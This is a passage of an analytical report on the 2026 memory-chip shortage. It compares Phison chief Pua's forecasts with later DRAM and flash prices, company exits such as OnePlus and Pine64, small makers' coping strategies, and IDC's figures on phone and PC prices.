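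DRAM prices split in the same way, but less sharply. On 21 July, Han reported record spot prices for DDR5 modules (*DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs*, 2026), and TrendForce relayed a report that second-hand 16-gigabyte DDR4 modules in Shenzhen had fallen more than 30% from their peak (Read, *Trendforce*, 2026). In *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'*, 서 (2026) reported that by mid-November DRAM sellers were cutting spot prices to clear stock while buyers waited for further cuts, and that DDR4 was weakest. Contract prices for PC DRAM still rose to a record that month, their eighth rise in a row.

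Spot prices can fall for some time while contract prices rise. If the spot price starts 40% above the contract price, as Team Group's range suggests, it can fall 29% before reaching that contract price. Small firms depend more on the spot market, so they paid the premium and would also be the first to benefit from the fall.

### Chinese supply

Pua had called the expansion of Chinese factories a drop in the bucket, which looks too dismissive for DRAM. Counterpoint put CXMT's share of DRAM revenue at 5% in the third quarter of 2025 and 9% a year later. Total DRAM revenue grew 4.69 times over that year, so CXMT's must have grown about 8.4 times (4.69 × 9/5). If its prices rose as much as the market average, it shipped almost twice as many bits as a year earlier.

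The true increase was probably smaller, since CXMT sells mainly ordinary DRAM, whose price rose more than HBM's. Even so, CXMT could account for most of the growth in global DRAM shipments if these rose by only 4% over the year. CXMT's extra supply clearly wasn't enough to stop prices rising.

Chinese supply may have had more effect on flash prices. HardverFokusz reports that YMTC had 14% of the market in the second quarter, and Bank of America cited flash makers' competition for market share as one reason prices fell in the autumn. Weak demand from PC and phone makers was another, so YMTC's contribution is hard to isolate.

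There is little evidence on whether Chinese chips were cheap. In the headline of Lee's article, Acer's chairman describes Chinese memory as disruptive to pricing, which suggests that it undercut other suppliers. According to the headline of Han's July article, China-made DDR5 chips were narrowing the price gap, probably because Chinese suppliers were charging more. Both headlines could be true if Chinese chips were still cheaper, but by less than before. According to Edaily, some customers in China thought memory in general was too expensive and had begun to put off purchases by December.

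### Data-center spending and the fall in chip shares

In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and NAND flash would take 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It forecast that their total spending would grow by 98% in 2026 and by another 50% in 2027.

These figures imply that in 2027 cloud companies would more than double their spending on memory while spending about 9% less on processors, buildings and power equipment. If total spending in 2025 was 100, it is 198 in 2026, with 93 for memory and 105 for everything else, and 297 in 2027, with 202 for memory and 95 for everything else. That is hard to believe of companies that are expanding, because memory is of little use without processors. The 68% share for memory in 2027 is probably too high, and TrendForce's own later forecasts of slower price rises for DRAM and falling prices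 for flash make it even less likely.

The 47% figure for 2026 is easier to accept, and it weakens the February argument that data centers could easily outbid phone makers because memory was only 5 or 6% of the cost in the server market. When memory takes nearly half the budget, a cloud company has to care about the price too.

Chip shares fell in the autumn, and Ehsan reported in early December that Sandisk and Micron shares were among those that fell. There is little sign that this reduced orders for memory. Bank of America reported that large cloud companies were ordering less flash, but the reported explanation was not about share prices. TrendForce kept its fourth-quarter DRAM forecast unchanged. Investors may well have sold instead because they expected memory prices to fall. Any effect on orders would also take time to appear, because many of the largest customers are already committed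 to long-term agreements.

### Pua's statements in July and November

In July Pua said demand from cloud companies, servers and AI PCs might reduce the severe swings in flash prices, according to Han. The first fall in the benchmark price came four months later. This doesn't refute him, because he was talking about a gradual change and data-center SSDs were still getting more expensive. But spot prices dropped 20% within about a month, the kind of swing he hoped would become rarer.

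By 10 November he was predicting that AI demand would surge again after the Lunar New Year, which falls on 6 February 2027. He expected this to tighten the supply of flash and increase competition for high-capacity TLC and QLC chips (Han, *Phison locks in 70% of its 2027 NAND supply*, 2026). The word "again" suggests that he too saw a pause in demand. He was now talking about flash for large data-center drives, whereas much of his February interview had concerned eMMC for cheap devices.

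By then Phison had secured more than 70% of the flash it wanted for 2027, which shows that its chief executive was acting on his prediction. If he is wrong, Phison could end up paying more than its competitors for any flash it had agreed to buy at a fixed price.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

By late November, most forecasters expected DRAM and flash prices to diverge. TrendForce thought flash contract prices could start falling in the first quarter of 2027, but its central scenario had no broad fall in ordinary DRAM prices until the first quarter of 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). Edaily's *내년 D램 공급난 지속…낸드는 가격 하락 전환 전망* (2026) attributes the different outlook for flash to slower growth in demand and higher output.

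EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise 5 to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8% in the second, and 0 to 5% in each of the last two. Together these rises would leave prices 8 to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. This forecast is not entirely consistent with a report from 6 November, less than two weeks earlier, cited by TechRadar, in which TrendForce expected DRAM price increases to gain momentum in the first quarter.

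An analyst quoted in Edaily's *“반도체 가격 떨어져도 계약가 올랐다…비관론 정점”* (2026) expected Samsung's and SK Hynix's average DRAM prices to be 40% higher in 2027 than in 2026. This is almost the same as TrendForce's forecast, whose midpoints put the 2027 average about 45% higher. The increase looks much larger when expressed as a yearly average because DRAM was far cheaper in early 2026 than at the end of the year, which lowers the 2026 average. Even if prices stopped rising in December 2026, the 2027 average would be about 27% higher.

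The table lists the other main forecasts. Silicon Motion's is from Han (2026), *Memory shortage to worsen in 2027 as AI inference strains supply*, and SK Hynix's is from Herbst.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Motion | July | Shortage worse in 2027, no easing before the second half of 2028 |
| Acer | September | PC prices rise until they reverse in the second half of 2027 |
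| SK Hynix | October | Shortage lasts until 2030 |
| Team Group | November | No fall in prices in 2027, balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest |
| Transcend | November | DRAM and flash prices level off, with little chance of a fall |
| Counterpoint | November | Smaller DRAM increases until March 2027, stable prices from mid-2027 |
| Bank of America | November | Flash for PCs and phones 5–10% cheaper in early 2027, data-center flash steady |

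The longest forecasts come from companies that profit from high prices, while the table's two forecasts of lower prices come from a bank and a PC maker, which has to buy its memory. Transcend is an exception because it sells memory but saw little room for further increases. SK Hynix has some hard evidence for its forecast, since long-term agreements already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. But these agreements only show what customers were willing to promise in 2026, and their terms may allow prices to fall.

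Pua's forecast of a flash shortage until 2030 now looks doubtful for the kinds used in PCs and phones. It remains plausible for data-center flash, where even Bank of America expected prices to hold in early 2027. Cheaper flash would be only limited help to a small device maker, because its product also needs DRAM, which in TrendForce's central scenario will cost more throughout 2027 than it did in December 2026.

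## Closures, halted production and dropped products by December 2026

By early December 2026 there was no credible report of a phone, PC, television or router maker going bankrupt for lack of memory. The milder half of the forecast Pua had agreed with, that companies would drop products, had come true. In July the phone brand OnePlus stopped launching products in Europe and North America, and in August the small hardware maker Pine64 stopped producing its Linux devices. A few small companies may have failed without being reported, but the deaths "in large numbers" that the X summary of Pua's interview predicted for consumer electronics would have been hard to miss.

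The table lists the main cases, with the most serious outcomes first.

| Outcome | Company | Date in 2026 | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy for lack of memory | None known | – | – |
| Left a market | OnePlus, a brand of the large phone maker Oppo (Europe and North America) | July | "Global strategy adjustment", according to OnePlus |
| Left a market | Realme, Oppo's budget brand (China) | July | Consolidating resources, according to Oppo |
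| Stopped production | Pine64, a small maker of Linux devices | August | Shortage of DRAM and eMMC, according to Pine64 |
| Cancelled a phone | CMF, a budget phone brand | By 1 July | Memory shortage, according to the press |
| Cut the memory in existing orders | Framework, a small laptop maker | July | Sudden rise in the price of memory modules |
| Made recycled memory the default | Commodore, a small phone seller | June | Memory prices |
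| Designed a second circuit board | Jolla, a small phone maker | By September | Uncertain supply |
| Bought chips in tiny lots | Purism, a small computer and phone maker | November | Memory shortage |

### How to tell whether memory was the cause

Some electronics companies go bankrupt every year, so a bankruptcy during a shortage proves little by itself. If a country has 1,000 small electronics firms and 2% of them fail in an ordinary year, about 20 will close without any shortage, and chance alone will often change that number by four or five. So 25 closures would be weak evidence that the shortage was putting firms out of business, while 40 would be strong evidence. Without a count like this, the only option is to look at each case.

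The chip designer Tachyum filed for bankruptcy during the period Pua had been talking about, but cheap and plentiful memory would not have saved it, because it had no processor to sell. Tom's Hardware's *Tachyum, developer of heavily-delayed universal Prodigy processor, voluntarily files for bankruptcy* reported the filing, in Bratislava, on 2 November 2026. Tachyum had introduced its Prodigy processor in 2018 and planned to send the finished design to a factory in 2019, but eight years after the introduction it had still not demonstrated a working chip. The filing followed a court order, which came after the company had repeatedly missed its development and production milestones.

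The German battery maker Varta, which was about 130 years old, collapsed in July. Sohail (2026), in *The AI Boom Helped Memory Makers Escape Apple’s Tyranny*, blames the loss of a contract with Apple. Varta and Tachyum could both be counted among the electronics companies that failed in 2026, but the memory shortage did not close either of them.

A convincing case would be a company that was healthy before the shortage, named memory as the reason for its closure or cuts, and had trouble only with products that need memory. The company's own explanation is the best place to start, but it needs checking, because managers would generally rather blame a worldwide shortage than weak demand for their product. A company that is running out of chips may also keep quiet about it, because customers might order elsewhere if they knew.

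Bankruptcies can also come months after a company runs out of chips. The imaginary media-player maker described earlier could last five months without sales, so if it used its last chips in September, it would not run out of money until February 2027. The lack of bankruptcies by early December therefore counts less against the idea that the shortage could close companies than against Pua's timing, since he had agreed to a timeframe of the second half of 2026 and less than four weeks of it remained.

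### OnePlus leaves Europe and North America

OnePlus started in 2014, selling phones with expensive features for hundreds of dollars less than Apple's or Samsung's. On 16 July 2026 it announced that it would launch no more products in Europe or North America. It promised to continue software updates and repairs for existing devices, according to *China's OnePlus exits US and European markets as smartphone memory pain deepens* (Deng, 2026). The same day its parent company, Oppo, said that Realme, its budget brand, would stop launching products in China and focus on other countries.

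Deng's article links OnePlus's exit to the memory shortage, as its title indicates. The Next Web goes further, arguing that the shortage had made OnePlus's whole approach of selling good hardware at a low price "structurally uneconomic". It reports that the price of LPDDR, the DRAM used in phones, had risen by 250% in a year, to three and a half times its earlier level. The argument is plausible because OnePlus's cheaper Nord phones depended on inexpensive parts.

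OnePlus itself didn't mention memory when it announced the decision. In its post, quoted by Techlicious, the company attributed the exit to a "proactive global strategy adjustment". Android Authority reports that Oppo did not impose the decision and that OnePlus did not make it alone.

OnePlus had also been in trouble before memory became expensive. Smartprix's *A New Rumor Says OnePlus Is Leaving Western Markets* reports that its shipments fell by 20% in 2024 and that its market share in India and China had nearly collapsed. In the United States it sold far fewer phones than even Motorola and Google, according to MacRumors' *OnePlus to Pull Out of US and Europe* (2026). TechNave's *OnePlus could shut down its global operation in April 2026* reported that it had been cutting staff in Europe and the United States for a year.

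Oppo's other plans are the best evidence that the memory shortage was only part of the reason. Android Authority reported that Oppo would stay in Europe and planned to offer more products there. Oppo's phones need the same kinds of memory as OnePlus's, and a company that could not get or afford memory would be unlikely to expand. Oppo probably had three brands competing for a limited supply of expensive parts and kept each one only where it sold well. Poor sales had already made an exit likely, and the shortage probably made it happen sooner.

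OnePlus therefore fits Pua's warning only loosely. It left two markets in the second half of the year, as he had expected some companies to do. But his warning was about companies that could not get the components they needed, and nothing suggests that Oppo was one of them. OnePlus also continued in China and told Android Authority that its Indian business was operating as usual, although MacRumors had reported that it was expected to withdraw from India in 2027.

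### Pine64 stops making Linux devices

In August 2026 Pine64 announced that it had no plans to make more Linux devices in the near future because of the shortage of DRAM and eMMC. Pine64 describes itself as a community-driven project, and its shop, PineStore, sells inexpensive hardware to people who want to run or develop free software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pine64 halts all Linux hardware manufacturing through at least mid-2027*, the decision covered all its single-board computers (complete computers on one small circuit board), the PinePhone family, the PineTab2 tablet and the PineNote e-reader. Pine64 expected its remaining stock of tablets and e-readers to last about three months, so they had probably sold out by early December.

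Pine64 kept making its smartwatch, smart speaker and soldering iron. These use microcontrollers, simple processors with a little memory on the same chip, so they need neither eMMC nor separate DRAM. It's FOSS's *PINE64 is Halting its Linux Hardware Line* quotes the company as saying it would keep expanding this range. It was also preparing a new watch, the PineTime Pro.

Pine64 stopped making the products that need DRAM and eMMC but continued making the others. It sold both groups in the same shop to similar customers, so comparing them is about as close to an experiment on the shortage's effects as is available. If the whole business had been failing, Pine64 would probably have cut back on both.

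The phones are weaker evidence of the shortage's effects than the tablet and e-reader. PINE64 (2025) had already discontinued the PinePhone Pro because of low sales, before the steepest rise in memory prices. In *PINE64 Teases the PineTime Pro Smartwatch*, Halfacree quotes a Pine64 update that gives several reasons for not making a PinePhone 2, including the chip shortage, PineStore's view that another phone was too risky financially, and competition from old Android phones running Linux, which were cheaper and more powerful.

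Pine64 hasn't promised to restart production in mid-2027, though many headlines said that it would stop until at least then. Wallen's *Pine64 Halts Production of Linux Devices* quotes the company as writing that any further production "depends on the pricing situation for those components after mid 2027". Its Linux devices need DRAM, and TrendForce expects no broad fall in DRAM prices until 2028, so a restart in mid-2027 looks unlikely unless the company raises its own prices.

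Pine64's wording also makes price the condition for starting again, whereas Pua had talked about companies that could not get chips at all. The two problems may be much the same for a firm that sells cheap devices, because richer buyers such as carmakers can outbid it for scarce eMMC.

### Cancelled and delayed products

The clearest example of a single dropped product is the CMF Phone 3 Pro, a budget phone. Johnston (2026), in *AI is officially starting to kill budget phones*, reported its cancellation on 1 July and called it one of the first dominoes to fall. Canceling a phone before launch costs a company much less than withdrawing it afterwards, because the company hasn't yet paid for most of the parts or advertising. Early cancellations are also much less visible, because companies rarely announce phones they decide not to make.

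By July, phone brands were cutting production and delaying new models because of weaker margins, according to suppliers interviewed in *Memory costs slash low-end phone output and pressure PA shipments* (Liu, 2026). Makers of power amplifiers (PAs), the chips that boost a phone's radio signal, lost sales because their customers were building fewer phones. The shortage could therefore bankrupt a company that had never had trouble getting memory, and such a case would not fit Pua's condition either.

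TechInsights' *The AI Memory Crisis Is Reshaping the Tablet Market* found tablet makers raising prices, delaying launches or giving up on affordable models, and described entry-level tablets as "quietly disappearing". TechNave reported that Asus had confirmed it would release no new devices in 2026, but didn't give Asus's reason. "Devices" must mean phones here, since Asus was still releasing laptops in August.

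The Steam Machine, a small gaming PC from the games company Valve, is the best-known product associated with a delay, but it is poor evidence for the forecast. Ars Technica's *DIY PC maker Framework has needed monthly price hikes* (2026) named Valve and Raspberry Pi as smaller companies that had been less able than Apple to limit price increases. The article appeared on 12 February, the day before Pua's interview, and discussed prices, not release dates. A problem Valve already had by then can't confirm a prediction about the second half of the year. Valve also earns most of its money from game sales, so a late PC would be unlikely to put it out of business.

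### How small makers kept going

On 16 September Reuters published interviews with the heads of three small device makers, Fairphone, Jolla and Framework. All three said supply was a bigger problem than price, according to IT之家's *存储芯片短缺预计持续至2027年，低端数码设备市场承压* (2026). Raymond van Eck, chief executive of the Dutch phone maker Fairphone, said a company without an allocation of chips was out of the game. Van Eck would prefer memory to be cheap, yet he makes almost exactly Pua's point, although all three companies were still in business.

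Van Eck also said that memory could account for almost 60% of the materials cost of a phone that sells for about $400. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built* shortens this to "60% of materials cost", which sounds like a figure for Fairphone's phones or for phones in general.

In February, Notebookcheck had put memory's share of smartphone materials costs at more than 20%. In a phone with $20 of memory and $80 of other parts, the cost of memory would have to rise sixfold, to $120, to reach 60% of the total, which would double to $200. Average contract prices didn't rise nearly that much between February and September. Part of the difference is probably that memory already made up a larger share of the cost of cheaper phones.

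Fairphone had nevertheless not raised its prices, according to IT之家. On 18 August it launched the Fairphone (Gen. 6+), with 12 gigabytes of RAM and a faster processor. In *Defying RAMageddon with the new Fairphone*, van Eck (2026) credits the company's long relationships with its suppliers, who he thinks also like being associated with its mission. He also says that reusing the previous model's body saved the cost of a redesign.

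The article advertises the new phone, so the part about loyalty deserves some caution. Fairphone's growth may have helped it just as much. Its sales rose by 83.7% in the last quarter of 2025, and it was heading for $500 million in sales, according to Android Central's *I want a phone I can actually fix*. A supplier choosing between small customers has good reason to prefer one that is likely to order more next year. The saving on the redesign is also convincing, because a company that sells relatively few phones has to recover more of the cost of a new design from each one.

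Jolla, a Finnish company founded by former Nokia engineers, did not know which parts it would get, so it designed two versions of its phone's main circuit board, one for a package that combines DRAM and storage and one for separate chips. Designing a second board costs money, but it lets Jolla keep building phones when one kind of part runs out. Jolla also offers extra memory as a paid upgrade. Larger companies were doing similar things, and a headline on the German site WinFuture mentions an MSI laptop with DDR4 or DDR5.

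Jolla, not Fairphone, tests for fake chips, although some summaries of the Reuters interviews could suggest otherwise. WinFuture's *Speicherkrise* (2026) confirms that Jolla checks samples from every delivery to make sure they are new rather than refurbished. Jolla's chief executive, Sami Pienimäki, said that sellers of refurbished chips appear whenever prices shoot up. Flash wears out with use, so a phone containing a used chip could fail early.

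Used chips can be a sensible choice if the seller is open about them. In June, Commodore cut the price of its Callback 8020 flip phone by $100, to $399, by making recycled memory the default and leaving out the earphones. Buyers could pay extra for new chips (James, 2026, *Commodore drops Callback flip phone by $100*).

Framework, an American maker of laptops that owners can repair and upgrade, stopped selling RAM modules separately in November 2025 and had raised the price of at least one of its computers every month since. In July 2026 its suppliers more than doubled their prices for LPCAMM2, a replaceable module of low-power DRAM for laptops. Framework raised the price of its 32-gigabyte module from $439 to $800 and its 64-gigabyte module from $849 to $1,600, according to TechSpot's *Framework nearly doubles Laptop 13 Pro memory prices overnight* (2026).

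Framework also cut the memory in some orders that customers had already placed. Mangalam (2026), in *Framework is downgrading some Laptop 13 Pro orders*, reports that some later orders went from 64 gigabytes to 32, and some orders for self-assembly laptops and mainboards went from 32 to 16. This disappointed customers who had wanted the memory, but it let Framework keep shipping laptops. Buyers can add memory to a Framework laptop later or reuse a module from an old laptop, which most laptops with soldered memory don't allow.

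Framework's chief executive, Nirav Patel, told Reuters that companies were racing to build up stocks, which made the shortage worse. Framework didn't have the money to do the same. It placed non-cancellable orders without knowing the final price, the delivery date or how many chips it would get. Framework bore almost all the risk, because it had to pay for whatever arrived while the supplier had promised very little. Amazon and Microsoft had also placed orders without a fixed price in late 2025, but they could afford almost any price the suppliers set.

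Purism, an American company that sells laptops and phones running free software, was buying memory in lots as small as five chips by late November. Pritchard (2026), in *Memory Chip Shortage Pushes Purism to Buy as Few as Five Chips*, reports that it had even turned to eBay while some PC makers were cutting back on memory purchases. Memory can evidently remain very hard for small buyers to get even as the market eases for large ones.

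Buying this way works only for a company with low sales and high prices. The cheapest Librem 16 laptop costs $2,899, according to Purism's *Product Stock Status and Delivery Lead Time* (2026), so an extra $100 for memory would add about 3% to its price but would double the price of a $100 tablet. The media-player maker would have to make 2,000 purchases a month to get its 10,000 chips five at a time. Purism's stock list also shows that the Librem 14 laptop, Librem 11 tablet and Librem Mini PC were out of stock in June. Purism does not attribute this to memory there and mentions new versions in development, so these gaps are not good evidence of the shortage.

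At least one small maker was still launching products. MNT (2026), which designs open hardware, reported in August that it was taking orders for a new desktop computer on the crowdfunding site Crowd Supply and preparing to ship a new laptop. Crowdfunding eases the cash problem because customers commit their money before the company builds the product. But it doesn't guarantee a supply of chips, and if memory prices rise between the campaign and production, the company may have to deliver at a loss.

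### The advantages of large companies

Large companies could buy memory early, which Framework couldn't do. Based on the TrendForce figures given earlier, a quarter's supply of DRAM that cost $100 million at contract prices at the end of 2025 would have cost about $196 million in the first quarter of 2026, $314 million in the second and $363 million in the third. A company that bought all nine months' supply at the end of 2025 would have paid $300 million, while one that bought each quarter's supply as needed would have paid about $873 million. The first company could use the difference to keep its prices down and take customers from the second.

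But it would have needed the whole $300 million at the start and a supplier willing to sell so much at once, and small firms generally had neither. ABI Research suggested in *AI's Brutal Trade-off* that HP, Dell, Apple and Lenovo might be able to keep production fairly stable through 2026 by using stockpiles and choosing carefully which products got the memory.

Long-term agreements mainly protect a company against running out of memory, since the price may still rise. Apple's contracts also got it better prices than the more volatile spot market, a Morningstar analyst told Reuters in January in *Surging memory chip prices dim outlook for consumer electronics makers*. He said Apple wasn't immune, though, and might need to raise its own prices. Apple had also paid hundreds of millions of dollars in tariffs the year before without passing them on to customers, while a far smaller bill could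 put a company the size of Jolla out of business.

Size also makes it easier to find another supplier. HP, Asus and Acer had started putting small amounts of memory from the Chinese maker CXMT into new laptops for Asia, according to *The RAM Crisis Is Forcing PC Makers to Team Up* (Barr, 2026). A company that sells in many countries can use Chinese chips in some of them and save its Samsung or Micron chips for the United States, but this doesn't help a company that sells mainly to Americans.

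Memory costs hurt Apple's margin and the profit of Transcend, a large module maker, but both companies still made money. MacRumors reports that Apple reached a record 20% of the world smartphone market in the second quarter, while Samsung, which makes its own memory, had 22%. Apple wasn't losing market share to cheaper rivals, which were less able to absorb the cost of memory.

A large company can also drop products without closing. Oppo gave up OnePlus's business on two continents and is still one of the world's main phone makers. A company that sold only OnePlus phones in Europe would have gone out of business. Pine64 is small, but it had a similar advantage because it could still sell watches and soldering irons.

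ABI Research expects stockpiles and favorable contracts to start running out in 2027, before new factories can add much supply. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, has called 2027 the "worst year" of the shortage for supply, though as a memory seller he has a commercial interest in saying so. A company's costs jump when it uses up memory bought at the old price and starts using memory bought at the new one. Any serious trouble at large companies will therefore probably come later than Pua suggested.

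### Did low-margin brands go first?

According to the X summary, Pua expected many low-margin brands to leave the market and low-end products to disappear. His prediction about products was closer to what happened.

Cheap devices are vulnerable because the amount of memory in a phone varies much less than its price. If memory rose by $10 per gigabyte, a $120 phone with 4 gigabytes of RAM would cost $40 more to make, a third of its selling price. A $1,000 phone with 12 gigabytes would cost $120 more, or 12% of its price. *Budget smartphone market collapses under the weight of memory shortages* (Killian, 2026) reported in July that memory had reached up to 64% of the total cost of lower-tier phones.

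Most of the dropped products fit this pattern. The CMF Phone 3 Pro was a budget model, tablet makers were leaving the affordable end of the market, and Pine64's customers expected low prices. The small companies that continued tended to have customers who would accept a higher price or less memory. Purism sells laptops for almost $3,000, and Framework's buyers had chosen a repairable computer over a cheaper one. (Micron's closure of Crucial doesn't count, because Micron wasn't short of memory.)

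Oppo's choices are the main exception to the pattern of dropping the lowest-margin brand first. It planned to withdraw OnePlus from Europe but keep selling phones from Realme, its lower-margin brand, in the Nordic countries, where The Next Web reports that they had been more successful. In China, Realme gave up new launches while OnePlus's plans stayed the same. A brand's sales in each country seem to have mattered more to Oppo than how cheap its phones were.

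The prediction about whole companies was wrong, or at least too early. Low-margin brands did not disappear in large numbers by December, and the best-known brand to exit had a wealthy parent and several years of poor sales. No television or router maker has had a well-documented closure, although Pua had been especially pessimistic about televisions. Television and router makers had cut their eMMC orders to a minimum by October, but a manufacturer can stop making its cheapest television without announcing it, so such decisions are more likely to appear in figures for production and retail prices.

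## Device production and retail prices in 2026

In an interview published on 25 February 2026, twelve days after the television programme, Pua told the Malaysian news site Free Malaysia Today that televisions, smartphones and laptops could cost 30 to 50% more. The article's headline, *AI boom could drive consumer electronics prices up 50%, warns Phison chief*, gives only the upper figure, and later articles often leave out the lower one. By December, the market research firm IDC estimated that the rise in the average phone price for 2026 would be just below Pua's range. It forecast a much smaller rise for PCs.

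### The Free Malaysia Today interview

Pua said chipmakers had moved to HBM and DDR5 because these were highly profitable, while set-top boxes, smart TVs, wearables, routers and some car systems still needed older chips. He expected the rising cost of those chips to push up retail prices. The cost of older chips explains price increases for televisions better than for laptops, because most new laptops use DDR5 or LPDDR5X. Laptop makers faced higher costs mainly because data center operators were bidding for the same factory capacity.

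TrendForce's findings in October partly support him on older chips. According to 蘇, SSD makers had started buying the kind of DRAM used in televisions and network equipment, because large data-center drives need DRAM as well as flash. The big memory makers kept cutting production of it, so buyers depended heavily on Taiwanese suppliers. Some PC brands were also considering a return to GDDR6, an older graphics memory, to save money, just as its suppliers were giving it up.

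Pua also said that a television may have hundreds or thousands of parts, but one missing memory chip stops the production line. He thought factories in Penang, the Malaysian electronics hub, might have to halt. Malaysia is good at assembling and testing electronics, but it doesn't control the supply of key components.

He said memory makers were using the prepayments he had complained about on television to finance new factory space. They had lost money in the boom and bust after the pandemic and would not invest without firm commitments. This explanation makes the demand for prepayment look less opportunistic, but it also means that a small device maker may be helping to pay for a factory whose chips it will not receive for years.

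Pua expected the shortage to ease in two to four years, between early 2028 and early 2030. IDC's December forecast of no relief before the second half of 2028, reported in 快科技's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026), falls within that period. IDC had been more optimistic in February, when its analysts Popal and Jeronimo (2026) projected that memory prices would stabilize by mid-2027. Pua's estimate has held up better so far, and it was much more cautious than his talk of a ten-year shortage.

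### How memory costs reach the shop price

HP told investors in early 2026 that memory had risen from 15–18% of a PC's materials cost to 35% in one quarter. This means the cost of making a PC rose by more than 20%.

Suppliers' other parts made up 1 − s₀ of the old materials cost and 1 − s₁ of the new one, where s₀ and s₁ are memory's old and new shares. If those parts cost the same as before, the new total is (1 − s₀)/(1 − s₁) times the old one. On that assumption, HP's materials cost rose by 26% (0.82/0.65) to 31% (0.85/0.65), and HP was spending between two and a half and three times as much on the memory in each PC.

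Retail prices depend on how companies pass on the extra cost. If an imaginary $1,000 laptop contains $600 of parts, a 28% rise in materials cost adds $168. The laptop would then cost $1,168, or 17% more, if the maker and the shop passed on only those dollars, and $1,280, or 28% more, if they kept the same percentage margins. Distributors and shops often set prices as a percentage above cost, and a more expensive laptop also ties up more of their money until it sells, but competition pushes them to keep price increases smaller.

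The table shows the same laptop with $100 of its $600 materials cost going on memory, close to HP's earlier share.

| Price of memory | Materials cost | Shop price, extra dollars only | Shop price, same percentage margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $600 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Doubled | $700 | $1,100 (+10%) | $1,167 (+17%) |
| Tripled | $800 | $1,200 (+20%) | $1,333 (+33%) |
| Quadrupled | $900 | $1,300 (+30%) | $1,500 (+50%) |

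A fourfold rise in memory prices produces exactly the 30 to 50% range that Pua forecast. He did not explain his calculation, so the match may be a coincidence, but it shows that his forecast was reasonable for a laptop. TrendForce's figures imply that the contract price of ordinary DRAM was roughly four times as high in December 2026 as a year earlier, although flash prices had probably risen less.

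Cheap phones are much more exposed. In the second quarter, memory cost phone makers almost four times as much as a year before, according to IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026). It accounted for over 65% of the materials cost of cheap phones. These figures imply that its share a year earlier would have been about 32%, and that the total materials cost had almost doubled. A $100 phone with $70 of parts, for example, would now need about $137 of parts. No maker can absorb that increase, and few buyers of $100 phones would pay twice the price.

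### RAM modules are not whole devices

The steepest price rises reported in the news were for RAM modules sold on their own. A Hong Kong shop manager told the news agency AFP that the price of 16 gigabytes of RAM had risen from HK$300–400 to HK$1,500, in a report that ChinaTechNews reprinted as *AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch* (2026). The new price is roughly four to five times the old one.

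A RAM module consists almost entirely of memory chips, so its price follows theirs closely. A laptop's price follows them less closely because it also has a screen, a processor, a battery and a case. The increase in Hong Kong comes to about US$140 to $155, which would add around 15% to the price of a $1,000 laptop. An article that cites a 300% rise in "RAM prices" as evidence for Pua's 50% is comparing two different things, because his forecast was about televisions, phones and laptops.

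### Phone and PC prices by December

*New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that IDC forecast in December that the average smartphone price would rise 28.7% in 2026. A further 16.5% rise in 2027 would take it to $682. These figures imply an average of about $455 in 2025 and $585 in 2026.

The table shows how IDC's outlook for 2026 changed. The February figures come from IDC (2026) and Popal and Jeronimo. The next two rows come from Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026), in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*. The third column applies each percentage to the 1.27 billion phones IDC counted in 2025.

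| Date of forecast | Phone shipments in 2026 | Fewer phones than in 2025 | Average phone price in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | −12.9% | 163 million | $523 |
| Second quarter | −13.9% | 176 million | $550 |
| August | −16.7% | 212 million | $581 |
| December | −14.0% | 177 million | About $585 |

In February, IDC expected the average price to rise only 14%. Pua's lower figure of 30%, which he gave publicly a day before IDC published its forecast, turned out to be much closer.

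However, the average price rises when cheap phones disappear, even if every remaining model costs the same as before, as GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) explains. Makers shipped 533 million phones under $200 in 2025, or 42% of the market. IDC expects them to ship 180 million in 2027, or 19%.

If phones under $200 cost $150 on average, the other phones sold in 2025 must have averaged about $677. At those prices, a drop in the share of phones under $200 to 19% of the market would alone raise the overall average by roughly 27%, from $455 to $577. IDC's forecast of $682 for 2027 is only 18% above that.

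The price of a typical phone will probably rise by more than 18% over the two years, but by less than the 50% increase in the overall average. The 18% figure is probably too low because some models leave the cheap group when their price rises, for example from $190 to $220. IDC's average therefore doesn't show that the same phone cost 29% more in 2026. Price rises announced by individual companies are more direct evidence, but less complete. Gangwar mentions that Xiaomi raised the prices of several phones and that IDC expects every major brand to charge 10 to 30% more in 2027.

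An official consumer price index would be a better test, because statisticians try to compare the same product from month to month and adjust for changes in quality. A phone that keeps its price but loses a third of its memory should therefore count as more expensive.

PC prices rose more slowly. In February IDC expected PC makers to sell 11.3% fewer machines in 2026 but earn 1.6% more revenue, which implies an average price about 14.5% higher. Gangwar reports a forecast of another 15.7% for 2027. Together, these increases would make the average PC about 33% more expensive in 2027 than in 2025, just inside Pua's range. He set no date for his forecast, so a laptop price rise of that size in 2027 would still fit it.

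Stocks of older machines partly explain the delay, since a laptop on sale in September may contain memory that its maker bought in the winter. According to 蘇, TrendForce expected notebooks built with expensive parts to replace older stock in the fourth quarter, which would hurt sales. But IDC told shoppers that the holiday season might be their last chance to buy a mainstream laptop at a budget price, and Gangwar mentions deals on laptops with 16 gigabytes of RAM for under $500.

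Memory costs may not account for all of the increase in PC prices. According to Lee, the price increases that Acer's chairman found hard to justify came from suppliers of many kinds of parts.

### Shipments of phones, PCs and televisions

Pua had said on television that phone production would fall by 200 to 250 million units. Research firms count shipments, the phones that makers send to shops and distributors. Production can exceed shipments for a while if makers build up stock, but over a year the two should be close.

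The table gives IDC's counts. The first-quarter figure comes from Popal, Scarsella and colleagues' *Samsung and Apple Grew in Q1 2026 as Global Smartphone Shipments Decline* (2026), the second from *Smartphone Market Insights*, and the third from IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

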